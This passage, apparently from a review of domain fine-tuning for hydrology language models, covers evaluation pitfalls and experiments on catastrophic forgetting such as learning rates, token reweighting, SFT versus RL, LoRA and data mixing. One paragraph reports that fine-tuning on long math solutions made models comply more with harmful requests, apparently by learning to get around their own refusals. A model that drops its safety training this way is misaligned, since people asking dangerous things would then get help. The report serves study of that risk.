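Written answers are closer to real use, but a person or a program has to mark them. Both HydroLLM projects used cosine similarity, which can give a wrong answer a high score for being on the right subject and can also reward an answer for its style.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the list of numbers representing each answer has three independent parts, for the subject (length 3), the style (length 2) and the claim (length 1). A part that matches the reference adds its squared length to the top of the fraction, an unrelated part adds nothing, and an opposite part subtracts the same amount. The bottom of the fraction is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

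| Answer | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Right claim, different style | (9 + 0 + 1) / 14 = 0.71 |
| Unrelated claim, same style | (9 + 4 + 0) / 14 = 0.93 |
| Opposite claim, same style | (9 + 4 − 1) / 14 = 0.86 |

In this example, both wrong answers score higher than the right one. The lengths are invented, and real lists don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why the measure may favour a tuned model. The base model could give the right answer in different wording and score lower than a tuned copy that gives a wrong answer in the style it learned during SFT. The measure is also weak on numbers, since changing "3 mm" to "3 m" barely affects the general meaning of a sentence but makes a rainfall estimate a thousand times too large.

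Other automatic measures also have faults. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context* points out that measures based on shared words penalise paraphrases. For example, "aeration uses most of a treatment plant's electricity" and "most of the power goes to supplying oxygen" mean the same thing but share few words. Using a language model as the judge solves this problem, but such judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers from their own model and whichever answer they read first.

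The article recommends splitting a long answer into separate claims and checking each one. In water science, some of these checks can be physical. An answer is wrong if it states that more water left a reservoir than entered it while the stored volume rose, however well it matches the reference. Checking claims takes more work than calculating a similarity, but a hydrologist would want to know about that error first.

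### What general benchmarks leave out

The measured change in general ability depends just as much on the test. MMLU and C-Eval mostly test knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues sorted MMLU's 57 subjects by the ability they test, they put seven under mathematics and one under logic. Suppose tuning lowered a model's score by 18 points in each of those eight subjects and raised it by three points in each of the other 49. Its average across the subjects would rise by 0.05 points. Some of the other subjects, such as physics, also involve calculation, so a real model would be unlikely to change in exactly this way. Still, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model can reason as well as before.

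Harmon and colleagues go further and count losses and gains separately, question by question, as Cho and colleagues did in their medical experiment. They then subtract the losses that luck alone would produce on a test with *k* options:

losses by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first part is the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, chance accounts for (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.02, or two answers in a hundred. If ten in a hundred went from right to wrong, eight remain after the correction. The paper's worked example gives about six, which doesn't match its formula.

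The same formula gives the gains expected by chance, so the correction lowers both counts by the same amount and doesn't affect the net change. The formula also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A tuned model probably favours many of the same options as its base, in which case chance changes fewer answers than the formula assumes and the corrected figures are too low.

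Harmon and colleagues used this method on 12 public benchmarks, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows their results for two specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained further on code and the other on mathematics. The numbers are percentages of all questions, corrected for chance.

| Subject group | Code: lost | Code: gained | Maths: lost | Maths: gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
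| Common sense | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Culture | 10.9 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 6.9 |
| Logic | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics | 7.4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 | 2.2 | 20.0 | 1.6 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| All groups, including two not shown | 7.6 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

In logic, the code model's score barely changed because it lost 9.5% of the answers and gained 9.7%. A before-and-after comparison of scores would have shown no forgetting. The mathematics model's logic score rose although it lost almost a tenth of the answers. Across all the groups, the code model lost about an eighth of the answers it had known and the mathematics model about a fifth, yet the code model's net loss was only 1.4 points.

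Harmon and colleagues generated the models' answers with some randomness, so some answers would change even without training. Their results for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, give a rough idea of how many. It had gone through further RL, which they suspect left it largely unchanged, and it lost 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%. The code model's 7.6% is well above that, though it has only seven billion weights, and a smaller model may also be less consistent.

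Although Alibaba built the model for mathematics, it lost more correct answers in mathematics than it gained. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and included formal logic, econometrics and naming geometric shapes. A test with longer written problems might give the opposite result, so calling the model better or worse at mathematics without naming the test would be misleading.

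These counts also depend on how a program reads the answers. Nvidia's Nemotron code-reasoning model with seven billion weights lost 17.7% of the answers, but it often put its answer inside Python code, where the marking program might not find it. The measured loss would probably have been smaller if a second model had picked out the answers, as in Hydro-SE Bench. Reporting both figures would be useful, because the 17.7% describes what a user gets from an ordinary request, while the loss measured with a second model would describe the knowledge the model retains.

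### Prompts fitted to each model

The wording of the prompt can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model scores 62% with one prompt and 70% with another, while its tuned version scores 68% and 66%. Tuning appears to raise the score by six points with the first prompt and lower it by four with the second. If each model gets the prompt that suits it best, the base model scores two points higher.

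In medicine, this affected the verdict on a whole group of models. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared medical models with their base models. They chose the combination of prompt format and worked examples that worked best for each model on a set of practice questions, then tested the models on other questions with three worked examples in the prompt. The medical models did significantly better than their bases in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the remaining 49.8%.

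They judged significance with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models each time. If nearly all the differences favour the same model, chance is an unlikely explanation. With the usual 95% threshold, tuning that had no effect would produce wins in about 2.5% of comparisons and losses in another 2.5%. The medical models had more wins and more losses than that, so some of them had really improved, but about three times as many comparisons showed real harm.

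In a longer study covering more kinds of tests, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with their base models on 22 sets of questions, eight of them about doctors' notes on real patients. On the notes, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. Most of them had been trained on published research, which is very different from hurried notes full of abbreviations and grammatical errors.

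Jeong and colleagues also gave each model further supervised fine-tuning on the training questions for each test. The medical models then had a small advantage on questions about medical knowledge, 1.6% on average, but none on questions about patients' notes. Whether medical tuning appears to work therefore depends on which kind of question is used to test it. For a hospital that wants help with patients' notes, the result on notes matters more.

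Earlier studies of medical models lacked many of the checks needed to tell whether domain tuning had helped. Jeong and colleagues examined the original reports on nine families of these models, two of which also handle images. The developers had compared six of the nine with the base models they were built on. They had partly allowed for the effect of the prompt in only two, and had tested whether the improvement could be due to chance in none. Jeong and colleagues also had to leave three models out of their knowledge tests because the developers had already trained them on those question sets.

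The medical results may not carry over to hydrology. Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models already contain a lot of medical knowledge and may have been trained on the same papers that the medical teams used. Water science is probably less well represented in training text. According to *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context*, academic papers make up less than 3% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and most of those are about computing, physics and mathematics. A better prompt is also unlikely to eliminate a gain as large as WaterGPT's, but it might eliminate a gain of a few points or the difference between two tuned models.

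Researchers have continued to use one prompt for every model. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (2026) reports tests of 41 general and medical models available in October 2025. The team knew that prompts strongly influence results, so they gave every model the same input format and asked for answers in JSON, a strict data format. The shared prompt may still favour models that happen to suit it, and a model that has become worse at following formats could lose marks for reasons unrelated to medicine.

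Fitting the prompts to each model also has a drawback, because it shows the model at its best and most users won't search for the ideal wording. An office choosing a model may get the fairest test from the prompt its staff will use. Fitted prompts are better for a researcher who wants to know whether tuning added knowledge.

### Margins of error

Even a well-chosen test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

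margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 80% accuracy on 4,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 4,000), or about 1.2 points either way. With 400 questions, it is 3.9 points. Making a test ten times as long therefore cuts the margin to about a third.

| Test | Questions | Margin at 80% accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvalWater | 10,202 | 0.8 |
| Hydro-SE Bench | 4,000 | 1.2 |
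| Hydro-SE Bench, 30% sample | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| Sajja and colleagues' textbook questions | 400 | 3.9 |
| DRACO, on urban water systems | 239 | 5.1 |

In *DRACO*, Taormina, Kyritsakas and colleagues (2025) tested open and closed models on drinking water and wastewater, including reasoning and coding tasks. They report that the best open models can match the closed ones and sometimes beat them. With a margin of error of five points on each score, models reported as matching could still differ enough for users to notice. Sajja and colleagues similarly report that their models match or exceed strong competitors. If their 400 questions were split evenly among the four formats, each format would have 100 questions and a margin of error of almost eight points.

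DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (79.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (79.4%) are effectively tied on Hydro-SE Bench, but the six-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring large models is clearly real. Running all ten large models on the full test took 83.9 million tokens, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller random samples of the questions. They recommend using at least 30% of the questions of each type in each subfield, because results varied noticeably with smaller samples, especially for calculation questions.

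When two models answer the same questions, the margin on the difference depends on how many answers changed. Suppose a base model gets 320 of 400 questions right and its tuned version gets 336, a gain of four points. If *g* is the number of answers gained and *l* the number lost, then

margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)² / *n*) / *n*

If a tuned model gains 20 correct answers and loses four on a 400-question benchmark, its four-point improvement has a margin of error of 2.4 points and is probably real. If it gains 60 and loses 44, the margin is 5.0 points, and the same improvement could easily be chance. The total scores are the same in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only if the team publishes the individual answers.

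These margins account only for chance in the selection of test questions, not for differences between training runs or overlap with the training data. If a test of 10,000 questions has leaked into the training data, the margin will be small, but the score won't reliably show how well the model answers new questions.

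## Controlled experiments on what causes the loss of general ability

To find out which part of domain tuning damages general ability, researchers need to compare many training runs that differ in only one setting. Most of these experiments have tuned small and medium-sized models on medicine, mathematics or invented facts.

### Learning rate

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Their main domain was MedCalc, a set of about 10,100 training examples and 1,050 test questions. Each gives a short note about a patient and asks for a result such as a risk score, and the training examples include worked solutions. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of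 short programming problems. For Gemma, they left out HumanEval, on which the model did badly before training.

| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

The higher rate raised the average domain score by 2.4 points and lowered the general score by 31.2 points. Each MedCalc score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences for Qwen3 and Gemma may be due to chance.

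The low learning rate did not prevent all loss of general ability. Averaging the weights of the low-rate Gemma with those of its base model raised the general score from 67.3 to 76.4, so Gemma had probably lost at least nine points in training. The low rate also made training slow, and Gemma's MedCalc score peaked around the twelfth epoch, after roughly 7,600 updates.

The best learning rate depended on the task. On ESCI, where the model judges how well a product matches a shopping search, both rates worked about equally well when the training answers contained only the label, but the lower rate worked better when they also contained reasoning. For a coding model learning mathematics from 395,000 examples, the best rate was 0.000005, and a tenth of that limited its improvement in mathematics. WaterGPT's team settled on 0.00005, 50 times Lin and colleagues' low rate, after higher rates hurt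 general ability. Rates don't transfer exactly between training set-ups, but a gap that large suggests WaterGPT could have forgotten less with a lower rate.

A team that measures general ability only with multiple-choice tests could easily miss this kind of damage. Lin and colleagues found that the higher rate harmed scores on MMLU and four other multiple-choice tests much less than it harmed mathematics, coding and instruction-following. C-Eval, WaterGPT's general test, is also multiple-choice.

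Other researchers have found tasks where a low learning rate keeps the model from learning enough. When Prashant and colleagues used a low rate to teach Qwen3-4B about their invented authors, it lost 1.5 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 under ordinary SFT, but gained only two-fifths as much knowledge. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that cutting the rate to a tenth reduced forgetting but left the model short of its target score, even with more epochs.

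The type of task probably explains the disagreement. MedCalc mainly requires a model to apply formulas, and the models already assigned high probability to most words in the worked solutions. A model can't infer the birthplace of an invented author, so it has to learn it as a new fact. Domain tuning in hydrology involves both applying formulas and learning new facts, and learning a clause in a local design code is closer to the latter.

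### Why smaller steps should help

Lin and colleagues also offer a theory of the learning-rate result, which treats a language model as a program for compressing text. It has four steps:

1. A passage with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. Learning lowers the number of bits for domain text, and forgetting raises it for general text.
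2. Each update blends the model's current probabilities with those in the training data. The share λ that comes from the data grows with the learning rate. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the model gives one of them 1% where the data would give it 90%. An update with λ = 0.1 raises it to about 2%, and one with λ = 0.5 raises it to 23%.
3. Choose a fixed domain improvement, Δ, and add up the side effects on general text of all the updates needed to reach it.
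4. The total has an upper limit:

increase in bits for general text ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. If Δ and k₂ are 1 and k₁ is 0.1, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.2. The limit stays above 0.1 however small the steps are, which fits the finding that a low rate does not remove all the damage. But the actual loss may be much smaller than this upper limit. Teams also can't use the theory to choose a rate.

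A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the average number of "hard" tokens (those to which the model gives a low probability) in an example. If a worked solution has 16 hard tokens and a bare label has one, the label allows steps four times as large. This would explain why the higher rate did little harm on ESCI when the answers had no reasoning.

### Surprising tokens

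Hard tokens, which the model gives a low probability, matter so much because they produce larger updates. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the right token had probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, and the update raises its score in proportion to 1 − *p* while lowering every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

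For a token with *p* = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the push is 0.10. For a token with *p* = 0.01, the loss is 4.61 and the push is 0.99, about ten times as strong. A few surprising tokens can therefore outweigh many familiar ones in changing weights that the model also uses for other tasks. In MedCalc's worked solutions, the typical token already had a probability near 1. The low-probability tokens were often technical, such as the number in a conversion factor for drug doses.

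Lin and colleagues' own remedy, TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting), multiplies each token's loss by a weight of *p*^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01. The program sets τ from the median loss of the examples in each batch. With τ = 0.5, the pushes become:

| Probability of the right token | Push in ordinary SFT | TALR weight | Push with TALR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
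| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As the model learns, a hard token becomes more probable and its weight rises, so training moves gradually from easy material to harder material.

At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 54.2. Ordinary SFT at the low rate did better overall, scoring 69.2 on the general average and 53.4 on MedCalc. Adding TALR at that rate raised the general score by 2.5 points but lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3. TALR is also sensitive to the choice of τ. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B scored 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% when τ was allowed to vary. Lin and colleagues say that the fixed value made the weights of hard tokens too small. That would make sense only if the varying τ was usually above 1, because a lower τ makes those weights smaller.

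TALR did worse in other teams' tests. When Prashant and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, it reached only 62.5% on the invented authors. TALR limits how much the model learns from hard tokens, which here include the new names and facts it is meant to learn.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two reasons a model might give a token low probability. The model may be unsure, with its probability spread over many words, or it may be confident in a different word, which they call a confident conflict. For example, a training answer might use "barrage" where the model gave 99% to "dam". When they left out the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared.

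Their method weights each token by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy:

weight = −Σ *q* ln *q* / ln 20

The sum covers the 20 most likely next words, and *q* is the probability of each. If all 20 are equally likely, the weight is 1 and the model learns as in ordinary SFT. If "dam" has a probability of 99% and "barrage" 1%, the weight is about 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing from that word.

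| Model and training domain | Domain change, SFT | Domain change, entropy method | General change, SFT | General change, entropy method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | +1.1 | +1.0 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | +22.7 | +21.7 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | +5.6 | +4.9 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | +1.0 | +1.1 | −4.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, using software tools | +0.9 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.6 |

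The entropy method reduced forgetting in every case. The 32-billion-weight model gives the best evidence that the method doesn't block learning, because in three of the five rows SFT itself taught the model almost nothing and so was easy to match. Diao and colleagues also ran TALR on the three mathematics models. In two of them, it caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT and taught much less mathematics.

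They attribute the damage to the very large updates that confident conflicts produce. But the combined push on the scores in the "barrage" example is only about 1.4 times that for a model choosing evenly among 20 words. The direction of the push may matter more than its size, because the push falls almost entirely on one strong preference that the model probably relies on elsewhere.

The model is sometimes confident but wrong, perhaps because an authority has revised a rule since pretraining. Diao and colleagues warn that their method would then protect the outdated answer. This is a serious drawback for engineers, because design standards in hydrology change often enough for it to matter.

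FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, adjusts the learning rate rather than the weights of individual tokens. They find that the forgetting caused by one step has an upper limit roughly proportional to η√L, where η is the learning rate and L the loss on the current batch. FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of one with a loss of 1. The implementation smooths L over recent batches and caps the rate at 0.00005. Steps are small at the start, when the loss is highest, and grow as the model learns the material.

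| Training on invented authors | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, general change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

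These are the best results of any method in the study. FINCH also did well on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language with little training text. Over the six combinations of model and task, the average general losses total 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a 93% reduction, though gains offset some of the losses in these totals. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers rather than common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points with SFT and 2.6 with FINCH. FINCH still made the model worse at judging its own confidence, though less so than SFT did.

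FINCH looks like the most promising of these methods for teaching a model unfamiliar rules, but so far only its inventors have reported results, all on models with at most eight billion weights. They didn't compare it with the entropy method.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2025 found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, using either SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or RL with a reward for each correct answer. They tested the models on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing unsafe requests.

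| Model and training task | Gain on the task, SFT | Change elsewhere, SFT | Gain on the task, RL | Change elsewhere, RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
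| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, number puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

A high learning rate may explain part of the SFT losses. Chen and colleagues' default for SFT on a model's own answers was 0.0001, a hundred times Lin and colleagues' low rate. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) addressed this by training dozens of versions with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs from each method. RL still gave better trade-offs on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools.

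Both teams trace the difference to where the training answers come from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT trains a model on target answers, while RL trains it on answers it generates itself. Many questions have several good answers, and RL tends to select those the model is already likely to give, whereas SFT pulls the model towards the teacher's answers.

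The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. RL can make it always correct by removing the wrong answers and keeping A and B in the same proportion. The divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. SFT on a teacher that always uses style B can also make the model always correct, but it moves the model much further, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

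Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while the size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. When the team chose the correct labels that required the least divergence, SFT forgot even less than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it trained on, and SFT could get the same benefit by training on suitable answers.

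The relationship was weaker in language models, where divergence explained 71% of the variation, and it did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Penalising divergence has not reliably prevented forgetting. Lin and colleagues added a small penalty to SFT and saw little benefit. Diao and colleagues found that, with a penalty, Qwen2.5-32B learned less mathematics and forgot slightly more than it did with ordinary SFT. Divergence is a useful warning sign, but these results make it doubtful that it is the whole cause.

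Training on the model's own answers seems to reduce forgetting if the answers are regenerated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues had each model write answers before training, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. The models still forgot a lot. When the team generated new answers at the start of every epoch, forgetting was mild or absent. This takes less compute than full RL, which generates answers at every step.

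HydroAgent fits this account, since SFT on GPT-5's calibration runs destroyed its persistence and RL restored it. But RL can only reward an answer that the model sometimes produces. If a model has never read the freeboard rule for a class of dam, it may never state the rule correctly, so there will be nothing to reward. RL is therefore better suited to calibration, where a simulator can score many attempts, than to learning a rulebook.

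### When supervised fine-tuning improves other skills

SFT sometimes improves abilities outside the training domain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. With more training, its scores on instruction following, coding and science recovered and then passed the base model's.

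The text of the solutions made a large difference. These are the scores after eight epochs on the same problems with three kinds of answer:

| Answers used to train Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Coding | Science | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and a final solution | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
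| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

Training on the human solutions lowered every score in the table, including mathematics. Many of these solutions skipped steps. They were also probably less like Qwen's own writing than the other answers, which came from a larger Qwen model. The result therefore fits the idea that unfamiliar answers do more damage.

The model's initial strength also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved little or got worse when trained on the same long solutions, and it kept producing very long answers. Ren and colleagues suspect that weak models copy the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully.

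More epochs aren't necessarily harmful, although in WaterGPT's small trial the C-Eval score fell sharply from the eighth epoch. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes through about 2,560 examples beat one pass through all 20,480 on most of the tests. Only a high, constant learning rate combined with 16 epochs caused broad damage.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They caution that the two methods used different amounts of computing and that RL is sensitive to the design of the reward. They started from base models, which may account for some of the improvement. Chat models have more general ability to lose, so the experiments by Chen's and Shenfeld's teams are more relevant to anyone starting from one.

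### Which skills suffer

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The training did not do the most harm to the subjects least like mathematics, though one might expect it to.

| Change after training on LIMO (%) | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
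| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |

Performance fell most in engineering in all three models, while history hardly changed. Even mathematics got slightly worse in two of the models. Engineering questions use a lot of calculation, so they probably depend on the same parts of the model that the training altered, without benefiting from the new mathematical examples.

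Zhang and colleagues examined that machinery with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, 100 of 28,672 features accounted for a quarter of the change. Scores tended to change more in subjects that involved more of the features likely to change (correlation above 0.7). The team could estimate this before training by putting worked examples in the prompt and seeing which features responded. However, they calculated the correlation only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate it. The method also predicts only the size of a score change, not whether it will be an improvement or a loss.

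For a hydrology team, these results suggest first testing skills close to hydrology. A model tuned on flood calculations could keep its score on history questions while getting worse at structural engineering.

### LoRA and full training

LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting dates largely from 2024, when Biderman and colleagues published *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They found roughly what the title says, but later tests suggest that the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the settings.

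LoRA barely learned MedCalc in Lin and colleagues' experiments, averaging 18.1 at the lower learning rate and 26.6 at the higher one. They used the same rates as for full training, but LoRA generally needs higher ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what LoRA can do. Gemma's general score with LoRA was exactly 12.41 at both rates, which looks more like a fault in its output than ordinary forgetting.

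After Prashant and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, LoRA learned about the invented authors almost as well as full training did and forgot somewhat less with both models. But LoRA lost 16.4 points on TruthfulQA, more than full training did. LoRA therefore doesn't reliably protect a model's other abilities when the model is trained to learn a lot.

The length of the base model's pretraining may also matter. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo, a model with one billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's performance more sensitive to any change in its weights. If this also applies to newer small models, a base model that is better because it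 was pretrained for longer may need gentler tuning.

### Erased or no longer triggered

Several results suggest that training often leaves a skill intact but stops the model from using it. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost abilities. One of those studies suggests that the tuned model misidentifies the task and responds as if it were still doing the one it was tuned on. That would explain why Harmon and colleagues' coding models drifted into writing program code.

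Ren and colleagues' experiment, though designed for another purpose, provides further evidence that models can perform worse without losing knowledge. Their models got worse at coding and following instructions, then recovered while training only on mathematics. Mathematics problems can't have retaught a programming language, so the models must have retained that knowledge. When performance was lowest, the models were writing extremely long answers and repeatedly following unproductive ideas, which would lower the score on almost any test.

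It is less clear whether the loss of individual facts is permanent. A prompt can restore a format or a way of working, but if a model can no longer name the capital of a small country, an example about another country may not help. Researchers could briefly retrain the model on half of the facts it now gets wrong and test it on the other half. If its answers on the second half also improved, those facts were probably still stored. None of the hydrology teams has reported such a test, so nobody knows how much of WaterGPT's eight-point loss on C-Eval was permanent.

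Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Ren and colleagues found that models trained on long mathematical solutions complied with harmful requests more often. The effect was much smaller when they removed the reasoning but kept the problems and final solutions. They suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, including their own tendency to refuse. A water agency that tunes a model on engineering reports should therefore repeat the developer's safety tests before giving the model to staff or the public.

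## Trials of mixing general data into domain training

A team can also protect a model's general abilities by continuing to train them. In general-data mixing, a share *p* of each training batch comes from outside the field, so the model minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − *p*) × domain loss + *p* × general loss

The update then takes account of algebra as well as dam inspection. Even a small *p* can matter, because many of the changes that domain text causes do little for the domain. Take an invented model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both at 0 before domain training:

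domain loss = (*u* − 1)² + 0.001(*v* − 1)²

general loss = *u*² + *v*²

Training on domain text alone eventually moves both weights to 1 and raises the general loss from 0 to 2. With *p* at 1%, training ends at *u* = 0.99 and *v* = 0.09. The general loss rises to only 0.99, and the domain loss still falls from 1.001 to below 0.001. The general data reverses most of the change in *v*, which did little to lower the domain loss, but hardly affects *u*, where the two aims conflict.

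Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace the idea to Robins, who introduced it as "rehearsal" in 1995. In 2024 Ibrahim and colleagues found that mixing in a small percentage of the original text also reduced forgetting in the continued pretraining of language models. Researchers have since tried to work out how much general data to include, and what to use if the developer keeps the original data secret.

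### A law for forgetting

The most detailed answer on quantity comes from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text. They then trained copies of each on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. The general share was 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%, always from the models' own pretraining data. That made 1,500 runs, and they measured each one at the point where the loss on unseen domain text was lowest. One formula fitted the results:

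rise in general loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B*p*)N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct domain tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. More domain text means longer training and more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. Mixing has the same effect on the first term as enlarging the model by a factor of 1 + B*p*.

For papers from the arXiv archive, A is 1523, β is 0.30, α is 0.74, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With the 41-million-weight model and 30 million tokens, D^β is about 175 and N^α about 430,000, so the first term is 1523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62. Mixing in 1% general data divides this term by 6.44^0.74, or 3.97, leaving 0.16. With E included, the total rise falls from 0.68 to 0.22. The typical probability of the right next token in general text roughly halves without mixing but falls by only about a fifth with 1%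 mixing.

Dividing the first term with mixing by the first term without it cancels A, D and N:

fraction remaining = (1 + B*p*)^−α

The proportional cut therefore depends on the kind of text and the share of general data, but not on the size of the model or the amount of domain text. The published constants give these cuts:

| Domain text | Cut in the first term with 1% general data | With 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
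| Mathematics exercises | 96% | 99% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 89% | 97% |
| arXiv papers | 75% | 92% |
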